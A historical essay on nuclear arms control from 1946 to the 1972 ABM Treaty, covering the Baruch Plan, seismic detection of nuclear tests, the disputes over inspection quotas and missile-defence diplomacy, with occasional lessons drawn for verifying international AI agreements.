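In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to control the technology. The State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American proposal, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. Their study is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

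Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first tried to design a system of inspection but gave up. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosive for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to work out what its operators intended. They cited an estimate that a single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. Each country's fear that its rivals were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

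Their solution was to change the rule that inspectors would enforce. An international Atomic Development Authority would have the sole right to mine uranium, to run the plants that produced bomb material and to study atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and operate small research reactors, and later some power reactors, under licence. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would break the agreement, whatever the uranium was for. "It is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", Barnard and colleagues wrote. An inspector who found such a mine would have proof of a breach without guessing at anyone's plans.

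The rule would have been fairly cheap to apply in 1946, when uranium had few commercial uses. It would be much more expensive for AI, because ordinary businesses also use advanced chips. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied this history for lessons about AI, say that one difference between the two technologies is that the nuclear supply chain is easier to control.

The consultants also addressed the risk that a country would seize the authority's plants. They accepted that no UN guard could defend a plant against the country around it, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one country seized those on its territory, its rivals could take over similar ones on theirs. This would lower the payoff from cheating, T in the repeated game described earlier, without relying on anyone to punish it.

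A weaker part of the design was its reliance on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would treat to make it unusable in bombs and then lease to national reactors. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the treatment, but thought it might need two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few weapons. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, denaturing does not work as people then believed, so the warning time might have been shorter.

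### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch accepted most of the consultants' design but insisted on adding penalties. The consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). His list of offences included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and interfering with its work. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

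Baruch's reason was that there would be no time for a long debate. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Several Americans, including Acheson and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, thought the veto clause pointless. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would be free to act, even to declare war, whatever the Security Council did. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had applauded the speech privately called the clause "unrealistic". An agreed penalty might have helped other governments to respond faster. But it could not have made a war with the Soviet Union less dangerous, and the clause would have required Moscow to give up its one legal protection in an organisation where America's friends had most of the votes.

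The order of steps that most exposed Moscow was largely in place before Baruch was appointed, though some accounts also blame him for it. Acheson's committee had already written in its covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs when the authority started work, yet Summerscales treats the rule that America would keep its bombs until controls were working as one of Baruch's changes. The consultants had also put control of uranium first in the schedule, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union early.

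### Gromyko's reply and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. Countries would first promise never to make or use atomic weapons. They would destroy their existing ones within three months and, as *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* in Papers Past reported, pass laws to punish violators within six months. Committees would then work out how to exchange scientific information and make sure that countries kept the treaty, and the veto would stay.

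The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded by listing earlier weapons bans that countries had broken (Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*). In July Gromyko denied that his plan left punishment entirely to national governments, and said the Security Council could impose sanctions. But he thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, and that it could not guarantee peace (Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*).

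Soviet officials knew that this was a weak position. The historian David Holloway describes their response in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's personal papers. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to his superiors that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov made a similar point to Stalin on 7 November and suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. This was a real but limited concession, because the veto would still have applied to whatever the inspectors found.

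At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Talks continued, and the Soviet delegation was still defending its position there in June 1948, according to the United Nations record.

### Who gives up what first

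The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted international control of atomic energy and a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about the order of the steps, and each had a reasonable argument.

The United States argued that a ban without inspection would depend entirely on the other side's word, that a working inspection system would take years to build, and that a country that disarmed before then could not tell whether its rival was secretly building bombs. It therefore proposed to keep its own bombs until the inspection system was working.

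Soviet negotiators could reply that the United States could threaten them for as long as it alone had the bomb. Inspectors would learn where Soviet uranium and factories were, and secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's few protections. The Americans could also halt the process at any stage and keep what they had learned. On these premises, the United States should give up its bombs before inspections began.

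The table shows what each side would be left with if the process broke down partway through.

| Where the process stops | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American order, after the uranium survey | Still has its bombs, and knows more about Soviet resources | Has revealed its resources and has no bomb |
| American order, once the authority runs plants in several countries | Still has its bombs, but has shared much of its knowledge | Has no bomb, but could seize the plants on its territory |
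| Soviet order, after three months | Has no bombs, but keeps its expertise and probably its plants | Has revealed little, and could continue its secret programme |

Wallace explained the Soviet complaint by writing that Moscow had only two cards in the negotiations, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He wrote that the plan would require Moscow to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

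A little algebra shows how much trust each order required. Suppose that the side moving first gains V if the other side completes the bargain and loses S if the other side stops. Let p be the probability, in the first mover's judgement, that the other side will complete it. Moving first is better than refusing only if pV is greater than (1−p)S, which means that

**p > S/(S+V).**

If the possible loss is four times the possible gain, the first mover must be more than 80% sure that its rival will reciprocate. Negotiators can reduce S by splitting the exchange into smaller steps, for example by surveying one region at a time while the Americans dismantle a few bombs. But the steps are hard to match, because the United States could rebuild a bomb, while the Soviet Union could not make the location of its uranium secret again after foreign geologists had surveyed it.

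The formula also shows that no schedule can help if one side does not want the final bargain. In that case V is zero or negative, and even complete confidence in the other side is not enough.

### Could any version have been accepted?

Stalin probably did not want the bargain. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They also had a propaganda reason to offer a plausible alternative, which was to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said that Stalin had not expected Truman to give up America's either. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) holds that Stalin would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty.

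Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. Many American officials regarded the bomb as a necessary defence for Europe or a source of diplomatic power, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Some historians even suspect that Baruch designed his plan to be refused, but the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study for Congress, calls it a serious attempt. These judgements are compatible if the consultants were sincere and the officials who used their work were not.

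Oppenheimer thought Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation. But according to Summerscales, he also called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and criticised American leaders for relying on UN meetings instead of approaching Moscow at the highest level. He thought it contradictory to preach openness while guarding secrets.

The best case for a missed opportunity therefore concerns 1944, before Hiroshima and Stalin's crash programme. Nobody can know whether Bohr's approach would have worked, because it was never tried. Stalin's spying suggests he already wanted to keep up, and a polite warning might have changed nothing. But the West would have given up very little by warning him, and by 1946 Moscow had reason to read the American offer much as Bohr had feared. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most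 American intelligence officials.

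## The nuclear test ban and the argument over detection, 1958 to 1996

After the Baruch Plan failed, the nuclear powers sought a much more limited agreement, a ban on nuclear tests. Public fear of radioactive fallout pushed them towards it. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. A ban would also slow the development of new weapons, because designers rely on tests. Nobody would have to hand over mines or factories, and each side would only need to be able to tell whether the other had set off a nuclear explosion.

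The United States and the Soviet Union soon resumed their 1946 quarrel over who should move first. The Soviet Union wanted both sides to stop testing before setting up controls, and the United States wanted the controls first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of scientists to study how to detect tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political question, but he agreed in May. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that the two governments expected different things from the meeting. Moscow regarded it as a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible, and they now expressed their distrust by arguing about seismometers.

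### How a seismometer tells an explosion from an earthquake

Sound waves and radioactive debris reveal a nuclear explosion in the air or the sea. If the explosion is deep underground, the debris stays there, and seismic waves are the only initial sign, as the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* explains. Seismic waves are vibrations that travel through rock, and seismometers record them as movements of the ground. P-waves arrive first, squeezing and stretching the rock as sound does air. S-waves are slower and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves spread along the ground.

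In 1958 scientists hoped to identify explosions from the first movement of the P-wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first rise at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. A clear downward first movement at any station would therefore point to an earthquake. In practice the signal often emerges so gradually from background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

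A better method compares an event's surface waves with its P-waves, because explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with P-waves of the same size. Seismologists measure P-waves with one magnitude, mb, and surface waves with another, Ms. An American test in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of only 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size. In Nevada, the average gap between explosions and earthquakes with the same mb was 0.8 units, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times as large (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3).

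Location also helps to distinguish earthquakes from explosions, since nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometres down. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and his colleagues found that 90% of events of mb 4.5 and above could be identified as earthquakes by their depth or their location at sea, and that comparing magnitudes was enough to classify the rest.

Smaller events are harder to classify because their surface waves disappear into the noise. They are also far more common. About 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and many more fall below it. A network can therefore detect many events that it cannot identify, and the argument over a test ban was mostly about these events.

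### Geneva, summer 1958

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. According to Physics Today, they had measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion. This was Rainier, an American test of September 1957 with a yield, or explosive energy, of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismometers had detected Rainier from no more than 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested.

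The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. Each land post would have about ten seismometers, and the network would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. Lowering the threshold from five kilotons to one would have required about four times as many posts, so in choosing the number of posts, the conference was also judging how small a secret test could be and still matter.

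The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* puts this at two to eight suspicious events a month, each requiring inspectors to search 40 to 80 square miles. The experts called the system "technically feasible" but did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted an inspection after every unidentified event. The Soviet Union wanted an international commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The two sides also disagreed about staffing the stations, because Western scientists feared that a host country could falsify its own stations' records.

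Eisenhower nonetheless offered to suspend American tests for a year while diplomats negotiated. Talks opened on 31 October 1958, after all three nuclear powers had hurried through a last series of tests.

### The data that reopened the question

One of those series undid the experts' agreement. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that new explosions in Nevada had raised the estimated threshold above which the Geneva network would identify 90% of events from five kilotons to about 20. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

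By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number in those two countries was approximately zero. Only two of the eight new explosions had produced enough data to use. Romney also thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, more than twice the modern figure. And he underestimated the magnitude that an explosion of a given size would produce. Seismologists relate magnitude m to yield Y, in kilotons, by a formula fitted to known explosions. Richards and Zavales give three versions, which imply very different yields for an event of magnitude 4.75:

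| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American estimate, 1960: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | About 10 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, published 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and leave smaller ones for later. It thought this would allow Soviet tests of nearly 20 kilotons, but at the Semipalatinsk test site the threshold corresponded to about an eighth of that yield. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that smaller tests stopped too. In May it shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have produced an agreement collapsed.

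Soviet scientists had objected to the new data partly on the technicality that the seismometers were not the model specified at Geneva. They also had better arguments. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two useful explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The American average also included readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, which lowered it because the structure of the Earth weakens the waves at that distance. When specialists met in late 1959 to resolve the matter, they could not agree on a joint statement and attached separate American, British and Soviet views.

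At the same meeting the Americans presented a theory that a country could muffle an underground explosion. The Soviet side asked why a government that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat. The theory was sound, but later experiments found a much weaker effect than it predicted.

The dispute improved seismology. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* recommended about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, which would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the noise. The US government, which had been spending about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology, soon paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations.

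### Three inspections or seven

By 1960 the United States had given up the idea of inspecting every unidentified event and asked for a yearly quota. The figures moved as follows:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Still wanted inspections | None |

The United States first based the number of inspections it wanted on the share of unidentified events it would have to inspect to deter cheating. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) puts that share at a fifth, while Richards and Zavales put it at 30%. Better earthquake records then reduced the number of events to sample. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), the director of the CIA records a conversation with William Foster, who ran the American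 arms control agency. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought other intelligence could explain as many as half.

A simple calculation shows what the gap between three and seven was worth. Suppose that 25 suspicious events remain, that six of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test site. Three inspections miss all six with probability 19/25 × 18/24 × 17/23, or 0.42, so they catch the cheater 58% of the time. Other cases work the same way:

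| Secret tests in the year | Caught with 3 inspections | Caught with 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 28% |
| 3 | 33% | 65% |
| 6 | 58% | 90% |

Neither quota would have been much use against a single test, but the difference between them was large against a series. Series mattered more because, according to the CIA director's memorandum, one new American bomb design needed six or eight tests to become even a limited weapon. But we cannot tell from the calculation whether a 58% risk of exposure would have deterred Khrushchev. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, regards both quotas as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The American record supports him, since Foster thought six inspections would be enough, Kennedy was willing to consider five, and conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system with no gaps.

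Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered a quota only to get an agreement. His figure of three inspections was not based on sampling. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already named a similar figure, two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. A Soviet official, identified as Zhukov in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, said that Kennedy's science adviser had told him two or three would be enough, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked".

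In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the remaining gap reflected "two different lines of reasoning" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first and leave the procedures for later, while the West wanted to know how inspections would work before it accepted a number.

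The number reflected the same Soviet fear as in 1946. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". When the American envoy Averell Harriman assured him in July 1963 that the inspections were not for spying, Khrushchev compared the West to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman reports in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that he suggested keeping someone in the room. Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

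### A treaty for the tests that outsiders could see

At that meeting Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because such a ban required no inspections. The three governments agreed on a text within two weeks and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It contains no provision for verification, and each side would rely on its own aircraft and instruments outside the other's territory.

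The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to slow weapons development. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued on a large scale. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Richards and Zavales argue that the technical case against a complete ban was mistaken. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what Washington had wanted in 1963, and the Geneva network, which nobody built, would have detected events about ten times smaller than Washington had wanted to detect. Their criticism of the estimates is persuasive, but it is harsh on the people who made them, because seismologists established the comparison of magnitudes only between 1963 and 1967, too late for the negotiators. Better seismology would also not have answered the military chiefs' main objection, since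 they wanted to keep testing whether or not Moscow cheated.

### Instruments on the other side's territory

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. By the formulas in the table above, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Semipalatinsk explosion would have put its yield at about 470 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987) traced the difference in magnitude to the geology of the sites. Government analysts also knew of the problem, but experts disagreed about how large a correction to make.

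In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's test site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by July American scientists were installing the first Western monitoring station near a Soviet test site. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended testing the year before and wanted to show he was serious about arms control.

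*Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes the Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests. Three stations formed a triangle around the Semipalatinsk test site, 200 to 300 kilometres away. In 1987 the scientists moved the sensors into boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less noise. The Soviet military kept the Americans off the test site itself. The US State Department was stricter. In November 1986 it refused to let Soviet seismologists enter Nevada at all, so they had to choose their station sites from documents. Those stations began work in early 1988.

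The teams set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to calibrate their instruments. They found that three stations at this distance could detect explosions as small as about 10 tons and locate them to within three to five kilometres. They also confirmed that seismic waves lost less strength in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Amramina and Pilipenko concede that specialists already knew most of this, but think the project mattered because it showed politicians what seismology could do. Pilipenko works at the Moscow institute that carried out the Soviet share of the work, so they may overstate the project's influence. Stations around a known test site also could not show how well anyone would detect a test elsewhere in a country as large as the Soviet Union.

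Official inspections followed under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other side's inspectors checked. The treaty at first allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year, the number Moscow had refused in 1960. Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country and checked what left it. Because the treaty banned these missiles entirely, finding even one hidden missile would have proved a breach. American officials had at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but they retreated when Moscow seemed ready to agree and they considered which American sites Soviet inspectors might visit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991) called on-site inspections "a regular feature" of arms control agreements.

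In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Reagan administration favoured a hydrodynamic method, in which technicians lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and technicians calculated the yield from the speed at which the cable shortened. The method works poorly below about 75 kilotons, and it can't detect secret tests because it needs the host's cooperation.

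The experiment also let scientists test seismic estimates of yield against an explosion that both governments had measured at close range. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P-waves and surface waves and estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used a different type of wave, recorded at four stations within 750 kilometres, and estimated 118 kilotons. In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol to the 1974 treaty that provided for on-site measurements and the use of three seismic stations in the country conducting the test. Both then ratified the treaty.

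### Who decided what was good enough

Scientists still disagreed about whether a complete ban could be verified. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor one. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* (1985) called a verifiable ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could rule out very small explosions. Both claims can be true, because they differ over whether very small explosions matter, which seismic measurements cannot settle. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, from the Livermore weapons laboratory, left the acceptable level of risk to "political and military judgments".

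Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988, while defending the INF Treaty, that verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant breach in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. This is close to the condition in the repeated game described earlier, where the acceptable delay depends on the gain from cheating. A measured detection rate for nuclear tests or AI training is only one part of judging whether verification is good enough.

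The people who judged whether detection was good enough often had other aims. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismology in the 1980s because they wanted testing to continue. Supporters of a ban had political aims too. Greater certainty also carries risks, and Daley warns that each increase in assurance under an AI agreement might expose valuable secrets, as Khrushchev feared inspections would.

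### A working network without a treaty in force

The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

Its International Monitoring System operates anyway. The design includes 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as Penney proposed in 1958. Fifty send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and 120 supply more on request. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and the sea or sample the air for radioactive material. Richards and Zavales put the seismic detection limit at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If their formulas hold for such small explosions, that magnitude corresponds to a yield of roughly 25 tons at Semipalatinsk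 and 150 tons in Nevada. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was smaller than a kiloton.

The Vienna centre distributes data and leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty puts each inspection request to a vote, instead of setting a yearly quota of the kind Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed over. Any member may request an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 states on an executive council must approve it. The council cannot meet until the treaty is in force, so for now no state can use the treaty to demand a visit to a suspicious site.

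## Two attempts to persuade Moscow: missile defence and nuclear winter

In the 1960s, American officials and scientists tried to persuade Soviet leaders that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could ruin harvests across the Northern Hemisphere, including the attacker's own. The Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the warning about smoke had spurred him to act. Historians disagree about how much either argument contributed to what followed.

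### Why a shield can make both sides less safe

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. Each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough missiles to retaliate after a surprise attack. The case against ABM systems is that they could undermine this deterrence, because they work best against a retaliation that the surprise attack has already weakened.

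Suppose two rivals, A and B, have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack destroys nine-tenths of the victim's arsenal. If A strikes first, B can still fire 100 warheads, enough to deter A. Now suppose A builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If B strikes first with all its warheads, 900 still get through. If A strikes first, the interceptors stop all 100 of B's remaining warheads. The interceptors therefore help A far more when it attacks first than when it is attacked, whatever its reasons for building them.

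B will probably respond with more missiles. To be sure that 100 warheads reach A, it needs 200 to survive, and therefore an arsenal of 2,000.

| | Warheads reaching A if B strikes first | Warheads reaching A if A strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a shield | 1,000 | 100 |
| A has 100 interceptors | 900 | 0 |
| B has built up to 2,000 warheads | 1,900 | 100 |

After paying for a shield, A could suffer an attack nearly twice as large as before. The situation in the middle row is the most dangerous in a crisis, because B might fire early for fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

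Real interceptors would do worse than this. Space has no air to slow light decoys, so they travel alongside the warheads, and the defender may have to shoot at all of them. But B's planners cannot count on the shield failing, so even a poor one may prompt a build-up. The argument would not apply if both sides had perfect shields, but nobody knew how to make one.

### Kosygin hears the argument

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and President Johnson was under pressure to build an American one. That February the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and his foreign secretary, George Brown, raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London. According to a State Department (1967) memorandum based on the British record, Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences would stimulate the other to build new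 offensive weapons, but he did not accept this as a reason to limit defences. If all countries could perfect their defences, he said, mankind could live in peace, and money saved on defences would go into offensive missiles. He asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way".

The last remark was a dig at Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, who had pointed out that offensive missiles cost less than the defences against them. McNamara made his case to Kosygin on 23 June, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin thought McNamara was proposing to limit only defences, and said he would agree if the talks covered the whole arms race. Johnson tried to correct the misunderstanding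 that afternoon, but Kosygin answered that he was still shocked by McNamara's remark about cost.

Two days later Johnson asked repeatedly when and where their experts could meet. Kosygin said that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first, and the summit ended without a date for the experts' meeting.

The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later put part of the blame on the setting. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing in private, according to a letter that an American diplomat in Moscow sent to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that August, published by the National Security Archive (1967). The lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin added that a diplomat found it hard to argue for an agreement in Moscow because opponents raised technical points he could not dispute. The American diplomat took these opponents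 to be the Soviet military.

The London record suggests that Kosygin had understood the reasoning months before, although a better presentation might have helped. He distrusted the purpose of the American argument. The United States had more long-range missiles in 1967, so a limit on defences alone would have protected its lead. McNamara weakened his own case in September by announcing a small American ABM system, which he justified by the threat from China.

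### The scientists' channel

Scientists had been making the same argument with less publicity. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957, brought together researchers from both blocs. This was Track II dialogue, in which scientists, former officials and other experts talk without speaking for their governments. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that a determined enemy could defeat an ABM system and that building one would feed the arms race. They proposed a treaty, and two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

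A smaller Soviet-American group led by Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, also met in Moscow, at the headquarters of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Academy, so he could quickly pass what he heard to more senior officials. Evangelista (2023) argues in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* that scientists in the United States had to compete with other groups for a hearing, while Soviet scientists' prestige gave them privileged access to the leadership.

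### What the 1972 treaty allowed

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty let each country defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to a single site (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), where 100 interceptors could do little against an arsenal of thousands of warheads.

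The negotiators also worried that a country could secretly prepare a nationwide defence and then complete it quickly. They restricted radars because large ones would take the longest of any part to build. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they could detect an attack but would be badly placed to direct interceptors across the interior.

Article XII of the treaty left verification to national technical means, chiefly satellites, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Each side promised "not to interfere" with the other's, which in practice ruled out blinding a satellite as it passed overhead. The two sides also promised not to conceal things deliberately, and set up a Standing Consultative Commission to hear complaints. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist who took part in these debates, credit the treaty with setting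 the precedent for accepting this kind of surveillance. Nine years earlier Khrushchev had compared Western inspectors to a cat near bacon, but his successors found it easier to accept satellites that were already overhead.

### Persuasion or fear of American technology?

One explanation for the Soviet change of mind, given in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), is the influence of an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts on a subject who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a preferred policy. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories and models. American strategists and scientists supplied these, Washington adopted them as its negotiating position, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty.

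On this account, the Americans had to persuade themselves first. Adler quotes Jerome Wiesner, who directed the staff of a 1957 government study of defence and later became Kennedy's science adviser. The study convinced him that no defensive effort could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war if the Soviet Union kept pace.

Soviet scientists gave similar accounts of how their side changed its mind. In 1983, after President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme, a group in the Soviet Academy wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, they recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that defences were futile and counterproductive. In September 1972, Millionshchikov had drafted a report that listed the ABM Treaty and five other treaties among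 the results of Pugwash proposals. Both documents are useful evidence, but the group wanted American help against Reagan's programme, and Millionshchikov was reporting on the success of a movement he led.

The rival explanation is that Moscow feared losing the race. American electronics were better, and in August 1969 the US Senate let work begin on the first two Safeguard sites, by the narrowest possible margin. Safeguard was a scaled-back successor to the system McNamara had announced, meant mainly to protect missile fields, and a treaty would stop it from growing. Soviet behaviour fits this account fairly well. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the Soviet Union worked on a national missile defence until 1967 and had several projects for defending its missile fields between 1968 and 1970, long after the 1964 conversations.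 It also kept the Moscow system and later modernised it, while the United States closed its only site in 1976. A government that had come to see defences as inherently harmful would have had less reason to keep one, although the Moscow system might have been useful against a small attack or an accident.

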